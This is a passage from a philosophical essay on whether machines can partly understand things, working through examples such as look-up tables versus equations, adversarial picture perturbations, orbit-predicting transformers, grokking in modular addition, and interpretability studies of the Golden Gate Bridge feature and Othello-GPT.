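A ten-year-old may understand noughts and crosses completely but chess hardly at all. If we say she partly understands board games, we mean she has mastered a small part of a large subject. A program that finds the best move in noughts and crosses by working through every possible continuation has mastered the same part, if it understands anything.

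This kind of partial understanding is compatible with the all-or-nothing view. Someone could hold that we either understand a small topic or don't, and that understanding a large subject in part means understanding some of its topics fully. Davidson would deny that anyone could understand noughts and crosses and nothing else, because understanding it involves knowing what a game is and what it means to win. The girl knows these things from the rest of her life, while the program has only the rules.

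Understanding may also have components. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, report that nearly all philosophers think a person can memorize an accurate explanation without understanding it, because she can't reason with it. They distinguish three kinds of reasoning that might be missing: thinking up explanations, judging between them, and working out what would have happened if things had been different.

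One of Kelp's examples shows that someone can have one of these components without another. A student has heard the correct explanation of how gravity accelerates falling objects. Then she hears Aristotle's, in which the acceleration depends on mass. She can't tell which to accept until she learns of a thought experiment of Galileo's that lets her reject Aristotle's. In it, a light weight is tied to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light weight should hold the heavy one back, but the pair is heavier than either weight and so should also fall faster than both. Until she learned this, the student had an explanation but couldn't judge it against a rival. A program that computes how far things fall on any planet has a different component, because it can work out what would happen if gravity were weaker, but it can't compare its formula with another theory.

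Whether having some of the components of understanding amounts to a little understanding depends on whether each is worth anything alone. Half an arch can't carry any weight, but someone who has learned two of the three tunes for a concert can play those two. A gradualist who finds one component of understanding in a machine has to argue that it is worth something without the others, as a single tune is.

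Finally, a machine's understanding might be of a different kind from ours. Khalifa and colleagues list understanding how to play the trumpet separately from understanding why something is so. A trumpeter may know no acoustics, and a physicist who can explain every note may be unable to play one. Their understanding differs in kind, so neither has a partial version of the other's. Similarly, a robot that catches balls and a program that explains their flight might each be very good at something the other can't do at all. If machines differ from us in this way, calling their understanding partial is misleading, since it might be complete for its kind.

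### Whether S understands T

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, suggest that people who argue about machines should first agree on a more exact question, namely whether a system S understands a target T. Much of the dispute over the Chinese room is about whether S is the man or the whole system. With a language model, S might be the model alone, the model with internet access, or the model plus the person prompting it. T might be English grammar, the meanings of words, or something the words describe.

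The answer also depends on what understanding is. Model-based accounts define it by what S has inside, such as an internal model of T, and ability-based accounts define it by what S can do. Either kind of account can also require S to have a certain history or experience. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex through their conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks that it understands only the first Alex is treating its history as part of what understanding requires. To illustrate the role of experience, they quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she doesn't know the word.

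Experience might also add to someone's understanding of a fact they already know. Someone may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this deepens their understanding or gives them a different kind, one that a being without consciousness couldn't have.

### A table and an equation

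Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer off a table of past observations. EQUATION uses the formula d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth). On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. The formula ignores air resistance, whereas the observations include its effect.

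For a fall of three seconds, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres. If the observed object really fell 42 metres, LOOK-UP gives the correct answer, 42. But if its table lists only whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres, which is only slightly too far. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 1.62 × 2.5² = 5.1 metres for the same time. This should be more accurate than its answers for Earth, because the Moon has almost no air to slow the fall. LOOK-UP would need a new table of observations made on the Moon.

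But EQUATION should get only some of the credit for the Moon. Its only input is a number of seconds. If 9.8 is fixed in its code, it will also output 30.6 metres for the Moon, about six times too far. It gives the right answer only if someone changes the number, and then we have to decide whether that person is part of S.

The accounts rank the two programs differently:

| What matters | Which program understands falling better |
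|---|---|
| The score on this test | LOOK-UP, by 83% to 76% |
| Success with new cases | EQUATION, because LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds |
| An internal model | EQUATION, because its formula contains the relation between time and distance |
| A history of contact with real falls | Perhaps LOOK-UP, for the falls in its table, if the entries are real measurements |
| Conscious experience | No ranking, if neither program has any |

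So an ability-based account can favour either program, depending on the test. Suppose the original test has 100 questions and LOOK-UP's 17 wrong answers are all for times missing from its table. If we add ten more questions about missing times, LOOK-UP gets 83 out of 110 right, or about 75%. EQUATION then scores higher if it keeps its rate of 76%.

Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, and each has a difficulty. If we judge understanding by abilities, we have to decide how far to generalise from the tests. EQUATION might understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. If we judge it by internal models, we have to say which ones count, and having the right one may not be enough. We would hesitate to say that a person understood Newton's law of gravitation if her brain contained the law but she regularly misapplied it.

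The choice matters for Dennett's argument because it affects whether competence without comprehension is possible. If understanding multiplication just means being able to multiply new numbers, a pocket calculator understands it about as well as anyone. To avoid this result, an ability-based account has to require other abilities too, such as recognising that a question about 29 boxes of nails calls for multiplication. The calculator would then have one required ability and lack the others. On a model-based account, a machine could be very competent and understand nothing, and we would have to look inside it to find out.

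### Real patterns

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, combines models and abilities in a definition of what he calls systematic understanding, which he goes on to apply to neural networks. A system understands some property of a target insofar as it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
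- Stable links connect the terms of the model with those of the target.
- The system can use the model to work out, at least approximately, facts about the property.

Freeborn uses Dennett's (1991) idea of a "real pattern" to distinguish tracking from memorising. A pattern in data is real if it gives us a description that is shorter than a list of the data and lets us make predictions that are clearly better than chance.

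Suppose that someone records how far a ball has fallen at every hundredth of a second for three seconds, to the nearest centimetre. At four digits each, the 300 distances take up 1,200 digits. The formula takes up about ten characters. Because of the air it isn't exact, so to recover the measurements we also need 300 corrections. None of them is much over two metres, so three digits each are enough, which makes 900. The formula and corrections together take up about 910 characters, which is still shorter than the list. Freeborn writes the general condition as

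L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the list, L(H) the length of the hypothesis, and L(D|H) the length of what we still have to add to recover the data. In a vacuum we would need no corrections, and ten characters would replace 1,200. If we measured every thousandth of a second instead, the list would be ten times as long and the formula would stay the same.

Freeborn thinks compression is necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding. A program might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. This short rule works for most photographs of cows, but it fails when the cow is on a beach. He therefore also requires predictions to stay accurate when irrelevant things change.

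On this definition, understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions and could estimate where they were between observations. Kepler derived the positions from ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from the inverse-square law of gravity, and Gauss explained that law by a field that spreads evenly in all directions from a point. Freeborn says that each understood more than the one before, and that even Brahe understood a little.

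LOOK-UP would be more like Brahe if it could fill the gaps in its list. For falls in a vacuum, its entries for two and three seconds would be 19.6 and 44.1 metres. Averaging them would give 31.9 metres for 2.5 seconds, while the true distance is 30.6. A program that did this would go beyond its list without using the law. It is a plausible case of a low degree of systematic understanding, and an engineer could build many other programs between it and EQUATION.

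Freeborn calls his definition deliberately thin and doesn't offer it as an analysis of the everyday word. A pocket calculator seems to meet it, because its circuits mirror the relations between numbers, it doesn't store a list of products, and its keys and display are fixed links. The machine that adds strokes on a tape has a weaker claim, because whether it adds depends on how people read the tape, and Freeborn counts links as part of a system only if they are fixed and work automatically, without help from an outside observer. Such links are one possible answer to what later machines have that Dennett's absolutely ignorant machine lacks. But labelled keys seem a small difference between a machine that understands something and one that understands nothing. Anyone who agrees with Dennett that a machine can do perfect arithmetic in complete ignorance will want to add further conditions.

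### Zeros and thresholds

Understanding can come in degrees even if some things, such as thermostats, have none, because many scales have a true zero. Speed comes in degrees, but a parked car has none. Let u(x) be how much x understands, from 0 for nothing to 1 for full understanding. Gradualism is the claim that 0 < u(x) < 1 for some x. Searle's complaint to McCarthy, that minds would be everywhere, applies only to the separate claim that u(x) > 0 for every x.

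Several accounts of degrees of understanding include a zero. In Freeborn's, a system that only memorises has no systematic understanding. Wei's logic contains explanations of grade 0, which can't support understanding at any level. Wei also doesn't count merely knowing that something is so as the lowest level of understanding why. In *Explicating objectual understanding*, Christoph Baumberger says that a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory. How well she understands then depends on how well she can use it, how well it fits the facts and how well justified her commitment is. Without that commitment, even someone who used the theory expertly would not understand the subject by means of it. A critic could accept all of these degrees for people and say that machines are at zero because they aren't committed to anything. So a gradualist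 needs a reason, beyond the existence of the scale, to place each machine above zero.

Even if understanding develops gradually, it may not come in degrees. Water in a pan warms slowly and then boils. Similarly, suppose ten villages have no roads, and people build one at a time between pairs of villages. At some point, a single new road makes it possible to drive from any village to any other.

Our distant ancestors comprehended nothing, we comprehend a great deal, and each generation differed only slightly from the one before. It follows that some of our ancestors comprehended in part only if we add the premise that a slight difference in makeup makes at most a slight difference in comprehension. If u is a creature's degree of comprehension, from 0 to 1, and no generation could raise it by more than 0.1, then going from 0 to 1 would take at least ten steps, and at least nine generations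 in between would have comprehended in part. Without that premise, u could have stayed at 0 for a million generations and reached 1 in the next. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view will reject the premise, so gradualists have to argue for it.

Neural networks sometimes appear to make such a jump. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network gets all its training examples right but does badly on new ones, then suddenly improves on the new ones after much more of the same training. Freeborn says people generally interpret this as a sudden shift from memorising to generalising. But we can't tell from test scores whether the change inside the network was equally sudden. A threshold can also come entirely from the way we measure. Two students with almost the same knowledge can end up on opposite sides of a pass mark, and Kelp's standards for saying someone "understands" can separate people in the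 same way.

The possibility of a threshold also weakens the case of the sceptics Dennett was answering in 2009. Even if there were no proto-thinkers, a long series of small changes could produce a thinker at the last step. That step would need no skyhook, since it could be as small and as blind as the others. It may be hard to believe that one slight change gave some creature a whole network of beliefs, but the sceptics would have to show that this was impossible. Dennett could therefore have defended the evolution of the mind without claiming that anything comprehends in part. He needs that claim only for gradualism itself, and he needs actual cases to support it.

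## Devices that classify, predict and calculate

Dennett did not name the devices he took as examples of partial comprehension, but three neural networks can serve as examples. One sorts pictures, one predicts where planets will be next, and one adds numbers. Researchers have studied such networks closely and can say a good deal about how they succeed and fail.

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes the rule the network ends up with, and people often have to do experiments to find out what it is.

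### Sorting pictures

Freeborn describes a network that decides whether a picture shows a cat. The network receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 brightness values. Its first layer computes many weighted sums of these values and replaces every negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, until a single score comes out. Suppose a score above zero means "cat" and a score below zero means "not a cat". The pictures that score exactly zero then form a *decision boundary* between the two groups.

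This is easier to imagine for a picture with only two pixels. Let x and y be their brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that training has produced this formula:

score = 0.3 − max(0, x − y) − max(0, y − x)

Each "max" turns a negative number into zero, so at least one of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the difference between the pixels. The network labels the picture "cat" if the pixels differ by less than 0.3. With x = 0.60 and y = 0.40, the score is 0.10, which means "cat". If we darken the second pixel to 0.25, the score falls to −0.05, which means "not cat". On a graph of x against y, the boundary is a pair of parallel straight lines, and the pictures the network labels "cat" lie between them. A larger network's boundary joins many more straight pieces, in a space of 784 dimensions instead of two.

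Such a boundary can have the right overall shape. In one of Freeborn's experiments, a network learned to output a negative number for points inside a doughnut-shaped solid and a positive number for points outside it. He trained it on 262,144 points, and the resulting boundary was a closed surface with exactly one hole, although nothing in the training mentioned holes. Freeborn counts this as understanding the solid's structure. But his points lay on a grid about a ninth of a unit apart, and the hole is 2.6 units across, so almost any method of filling in values between neighbouring points would also have left a hole. The network also can't output the number of holes. Freeborn used separate software to extract the surface and count its holes, and he describes this software sometimes as part of the system and sometimes as his own tool.

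In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a picture classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published what became the standard example. Their network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

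They argued that this happens because very small changes add up. Suppose a single-layer network has a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5 for each of 784 pixels, and a positive score means "cat". A picture of a cat scores 2. Someone then darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 3.92, to −1.92, so the network no longer classifies the picture as a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.14. So a classifier can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

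More than a decade of work has reduced this weakness but not removed it. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that the best classifiers got nearly 100% of the ordinary pictures right but barely more than 70% of pictures with small changes designed to fool them. Their own best network reached 74%. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise this to about 90% at most. They estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the changes alter what a picture shows. In a 2025 paper, Javier Rando and colleagues still described progress on this simple problem as slow. In 2026, Freeborn listed sensitivity to small and seemingly harmless changes among the characteristic faults of trained networks.

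A gradualist can compare the classifier with a young child who correctly sorts unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs. Freeborn thinks the child understands something about cats even if she can't say how she recognises them. A defender of the no-comprehension claim will reply that the child also knows that cats eat, scratch and hide under beds, whereas the classifier has only a boundary between lists of brightness values.

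A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues makes it less clear that the errors on altered pictures favour this reply, as they seem to. They altered pictures so that a network misread them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, so that a picture any person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures alone did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The faint alterations must therefore contain real signs of cats that people can't see. A gradualist can say that the classifier has found something true about pictures of cats, though the critic can still say that this has little to do with what we mean by a cat.

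Researchers could train a classifier to resist one kind of alteration, such as faint patterns, and then test it on others, such as fog, odd angles and new backgrounds. If it resisted those too, it would probably be relying on something stable about how cats look. If each new kind of change required its own training, the critic's description would fit better. But even a classifier that passed every such test would have only one ability, like Brandom's parrot, and would have no information about cats beyond their appearance.

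### Predicting the planets

Newton's law of gravitation explains Kepler's ellipses. It gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

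They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and between one and ten planets. For each system, they listed the positions of these bodies at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in the list. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always repeats the last position.

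To find out how the network had succeeded, Vafa and colleagues studied how it learned new tasks. Someone who has grasped Newton's law sees a solar system in terms of masses, positions and velocities, and can quickly learn any new task that depends on these. The researchers made up 100 such tasks, trained a separate copy of the network on each with just 100 examples, and tested the copies on other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

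They also trained the network to output the force on a planet. When they gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program should have found Newton's law every time, but five samples of the predictions produced five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. In one of the five, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

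A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network couldn't have learned it from the positions. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true force at two moments in each test system, which left only the distance to account for. When they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, the formula was still wrong. As a check, they gave a very simple program the true masses and distances, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples. The strange formulas show that the network's answers about force had no simple pattern in common, but they needn't be rules that the network follows, since a search of this kind always returns some formula.

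A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests what such networks learn instead. A token on a row of five squares can go left, go right or stay where it is, but it can't leave the row. Networks trained on lists of moves always predicted a legal next move. Yet on new tasks they tended to confuse the three middle squares, which all allow the same moves. To predict a legal move, a network only has to tell whether the token is at one end of the row, and this seems to have shaped what it learned.

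In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with the planets to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treating each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were next to each other and had to learn this from examples. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found it had learned this only roughly. In its internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't work out a force that depends on them.

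Liu and colleagues therefore gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, because otherwise each error in a prediction made the next one worse, and planets ended up in the sun or flew off into space. Then they varied how many past positions the network could see, and looked inside it for simple combinations of internal values that matched known quantities:

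| Positions the network could see | Fit with the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit with the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with a long view had apparently learned Kepler's ellipses, and the one with a short view had learned something like Newton's force. Kepler's method predicted far ahead more accurately, because fitting a curve to 100 points evens out small errors. Ranking the networks by accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly put the one with the shallower theory first.

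The Newtonian result needs some caution, though. If the time between positions, Δt, is short, then to a good approximation

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that is given only two positions and predicts the next one well almost has to calculate the acceleration, which for a given planet is the force in different units. Every orbit in this experiment was around the same sun, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the network rather than training it on new tasks. They point out that such a search works only if people already know what to look for.

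Freeborn built much more of the answer into his own experiment. He used Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, including 12 dates on which it stood opposite the sun. One version of his system learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations and filled the gaps between them, but it contained no model of an orbit. The other version started from Kepler's assumptions that Mars moves on an ellipse and covers equal areas in equal times, so it only had to find the measurements of the ellipse. It gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093, and the correct year of 687 days. Freeborn admits that it's debatable how much of this understanding belongs to the network and how much to the assumptions he supplied.

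A gradualist would place the network in Vafa's experiment near Brahe, at the low end of Freeborn's scale. The network can't simply have memorised its training data, because it predicted orbits in solar systems that weren't in that data. A defender of the no-comprehension claim would say that the network understands nothing about gravity, because its five formulas give a different law of gravity for each sample. That is fair about gravity, but Kepler didn't have Newton's law either, and everyone accepts that he understood something about planets.

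A test for Kepler's kind of understanding is still missing. Researchers could give the same network a few examples of a planet's eccentricity, or of the date when it passes closest to the sun, and test whether the network learns to calculate these for other planets faster than an untrained one does. If it did, it would have grasped something about orbits that it could use for more than listing positions. If it learned no faster, a gradualist would have little evidence of partial understanding beyond good predictions.

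### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number and keeping the remainder. Clocks work this way, since three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. The fixed number in the study was 113, so the inputs and answers ran from 0 to 112. The network takes two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its answer. Each number goes in as a separate symbol, so the network starts with no information about their order, such as that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

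Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. If they had stopped training then, they would have had something close to a look-up table. But after about 10,000 passes through the same pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and modular addition is the standard case for studying it.

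When Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart, they found that it adds by rotation. We can picture five dials. On the first, each hour is a step of 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. On the others, each hour is 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these 113ths. To add two numbers, the network in effect adds their angles on every dial, and then compares the total with the position of each possible answer. The match is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are on opposite sides. For 110 + 5, the right answer is 2, because 115 is 2 more than 113:

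| Step per hour (113ths of a turn) | Angle of 110 | Angle of 5 | Total angle | Match with answer 2 | Match with answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 226.2° | 223.0° | 89.2° | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 25.5° | 197.5° | 223.0° | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 328.1° | 293.1° | 261.2° | 1.00 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 318.6° | 309.0° | 267.6° | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 223.0° | 108.3° | 331.3° | 1.00 | −0.97 |
| All five | | | | 5.00 | −1.97 |

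On a single dial with one mark for each hour, 3 would match almost as well as 2, at 0.998. With five dials that use different steps, a wrong answer rarely matches well on all of them. If the dials all count equally, the best wrong answers for this sum, 18 and 99, each total only about 2.6.

The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of its angles, not by the angles themselves, and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. On the first dial, this gives 0.506 − 0.492 = 0.014, the cosine of 89.2 degrees. To check that the network depends on the five dials, Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding patterns from it, and its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the other patterns instead, the network did slightly better than it had intact.

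Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it at every stage of training. They measured how well the network did with only the five patterns and how badly it did without them. Both measures changed steadily well before the sudden rise in test accuracy. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built up the dials while it still held the memorised answers. The sudden rise came in the last phase, when *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that these answers had been interfering with the general method until then.

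Here a gradual change inside a device produced a jump in what it could do, which counts against using grokking as an example of comprehension that appears all at once. But it doesn't show that comprehension grew gradually, because someone who denies that the finished network understands anything can say the same about every earlier stage.

Later research has confirmed the main finding but also complicated it. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method in a different type of network, which reads its input one piece at a time. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies had found different internal circuits under different training settings, and proposes a more abstract method that all the circuits share. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*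 (2026), the random starting weights largely decide which dial comes to dominate each unit of the network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the dials' ability to do the calculation doesn't explain why training produces them, and looks for the reason in the statistics of the training pairs.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the rotation method a "clever algorithm". If the method is clever, the network doesn't know that, and nobody else did until Nanda and colleagues analysed it. Like the caddis larva's food sieve, the method has a free-floating rationale.

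Freeborn repeated the experiment with 60% of the pairs and saw the same late jump. He found that the network's scores followed a few regular waves, as they should if the answer depends only on the sum of the two numbers. He concludes that the network is now right "for the right kind of reason", and calls this an especially clear case of understanding. But the understanding is limited. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, it can't add three numbers at once, and its task never involved comparing the sizes of numbers, such as 110 and 5.

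For a gradualist, the network has what LOOK-UP lacked, since it uses a compact model of the clock to compute sums it has never seen. Someone who makes the no-comprehension claim can accept this and still say that the network has no idea what a number, a clock or a sum is. Retraining the network on subtraction would be one way to test how much it has learned about the clock. On the dials, subtraction only means turning the other way, so a network that had learned how the clock works should need far fewer examples than a new one. If it needed just as many, it would have learned only a method for addition. The result would matter to critics who think that understanding requires flexible use, but not to Searle, who would still regard the network as only a program.

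### Real but fractured

Freeborn concludes from cases like these that neural networks often do understand things, but usually in disconnected pieces. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. At its best, scientific understanding derives many facts from a few principles and states them in terms that suit the subject, such as mass and distance. A typical network instead has separate local rules, each of which works for some inputs, and it expresses them in internal values that don't correspond to anything in particular. This would explain why the same network can seem very capable on one question and incapable on the next.

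He calls such patchworks "monstrous", a term the philosopher Ioannis Votsis uses for a theory in which evidence for one part doesn't support the others. Before grokking, the adding network was monstrous in this sense, because its correct answer to 110 + 5 gave no reason to trust its answer to 110 + 6. Afterwards the same dials produced both answers, so success with one was evidence for the other.

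According to Freeborn, patchworks are common because training finds them easily and then puts little pressure on the network to replace them. A large network can fit almost any data in many ways. Training improves it in small steps, which tend to reach a collection of useful shortcuts before they reach a general rule. Once the shortcuts work well enough, hardly any error is left to drive further change. The adding network got past this stage because weight decay kept pushing it towards simpler solutions and because a simple solution existed.

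The hypothesis could easily be made to fit any result, since successes count as understanding and failures as fractures. It has content because it implies that patchworks should disappear when the training or the design favours simplicity and the subject has a simple rule to find. Liu's experiment mostly fits. The network came to represent the force precisely only when its design limited it to the two most recent positions. But the network that could use 100 positions wasn't a patchwork either. It had found Kepler's ellipses, which describe every orbit in the data with a few numbers. So a network can have a simple, unified description of its subject without having the deepest one.

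The kind of partial comprehension each device could have matters for Dennett's first step. The adding network is the strongest candidate for comprehension of some sort, but it would comprehend the whole of a tiny subject, which is compatible with the all-or-nothing view. The orbit network and the picture classifier would be better examples of understanding a subject incompletely, but their failures also give critics the most material for objections. The orbit network's predictions are clearly useful even without a fuller understanding of orbits, at least to someone who wants to know where a planet will be next week.

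Freeborn adds that much of human understanding is patchy too. A physicist catches a ball by relying on habits that work for ordinary throws, not by calculating its path from Newton's laws. On the Moon she would probably miss, but she would notice, and she could use what she knows about gravity to work out why the ball stayed up so long. But once these three networks have been trained, nothing in them registers that an answer was wrong.

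## Language models: what is found inside and where they fail

A language model learns from its errors much as the smaller networks did, but its training text covers nearly every subject, so critics can't object that it has only one ability, as they can with the picture classifier. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model connects what it writes about bridges, sums or other people's beliefs, and what to conclude from its odd mistakes on these subjects.

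A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers that we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. At first, the vector for "bank" is the same whether the text is about money or rivers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "mud" and "fish" shift the vector for "bank" towards its riverside meaning. Another layer then adds associated information stored in the model's weights. After the last block, the model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.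 Suppose that after "The best pet is a" the only candidates are "dog" with a score of 2, "cat" with 1.5 and "spoon" with −1. The model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives 60%, 37% and 3%. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

### A bridge, a board and a rule

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) assume that understanding something mainly means grasping connections. They look inside models for connections on three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things with the facts about them, and principled understanding connects many facts with a single rule.

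On the lowest tier, their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge. The text a model processes refers to the bridge in many languages and under many descriptions, some of which don't name it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3 Sonnet had a *feature* for the bridge. A feature is a direction in the space of vectors, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature is.

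Features are hard to find because a model represents more of them than its space has dimensions, using directions that are not quite at right angles. If two directions are 80 degrees apart, a vector of length 1 along one of them also extends cos 80° = 0.17 along the other. The model can ignore these small overlaps by responding only above a threshold, but researchers can't match each feature with a single unit of the network. Templeton's team therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild Claude's vectors from a long list of directions, using as few as possible for each vector.

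The bridge feature became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It was strongly active only for this bridge, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what physical form it had, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore influences what the model writes rather than merely accompanying it. This is good evidence about one feature, although ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still dispute how reliable sparse autoencoders are, because some of the features they produce fail on new data or are statistical accidents.

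A feature that responds only to the bridge could still be like Brandom's parrot, which calls red things red but can do nothing else with the word. On the next tier, the model's weights link the bridge feature to others, such as one for being in San Francisco. These links stay fixed after training. To test whether a model can also keep track of facts that change, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules. A single move can flip several discs to the other colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves. It did so even when the researchers left all games with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, out of its training and then tested it on those games.

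Li's team then used *probes*, small separate programs designed to read a fact off a network's vectors. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Simple probes did badly at identifying black and white discs, whereas more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The complex probes might therefore have been computing the board rather than reading it from the vectors. Nanda and colleagues later used simple probes to identify "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and these read all 64 squares almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the network's internal record of the board. The network then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record.

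The evidence for an internal model is stronger for the Othello network than for the orbit network, which predicted planets well but gave no consistent law of force. But Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, and the network still relied less on its record towards the end of a game, apparently because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie next to each other, roughly as on the board. They are cautious about this result because they didn't test whether the network uses the layout, and Li's team had found a weaker version of the layout even in randomly scrambled data.

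The clearest example of principled understanding is still the small network that replaced memorised sums with rotating dials. Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar division between rules and memorised answers in full language models. They measured how much a model's average error over many texts rose when they slightly changed some of its weights. Changing weights that the model uses for many inputs raises the average a good deal, while changing weights that store a single memorised passage hardly affects it. After they removed the parts with little effect on the average, the model was much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

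However, the general rule doesn't always determine the answer. Other researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments, but cruder mechanisms that respond to plausibility often override it. For example, if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, but a model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one concluding that all apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. This is close to Freeborn's fractured understanding, but adds that good and bad mechanisms often work on the same question at the same time, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them produced it.

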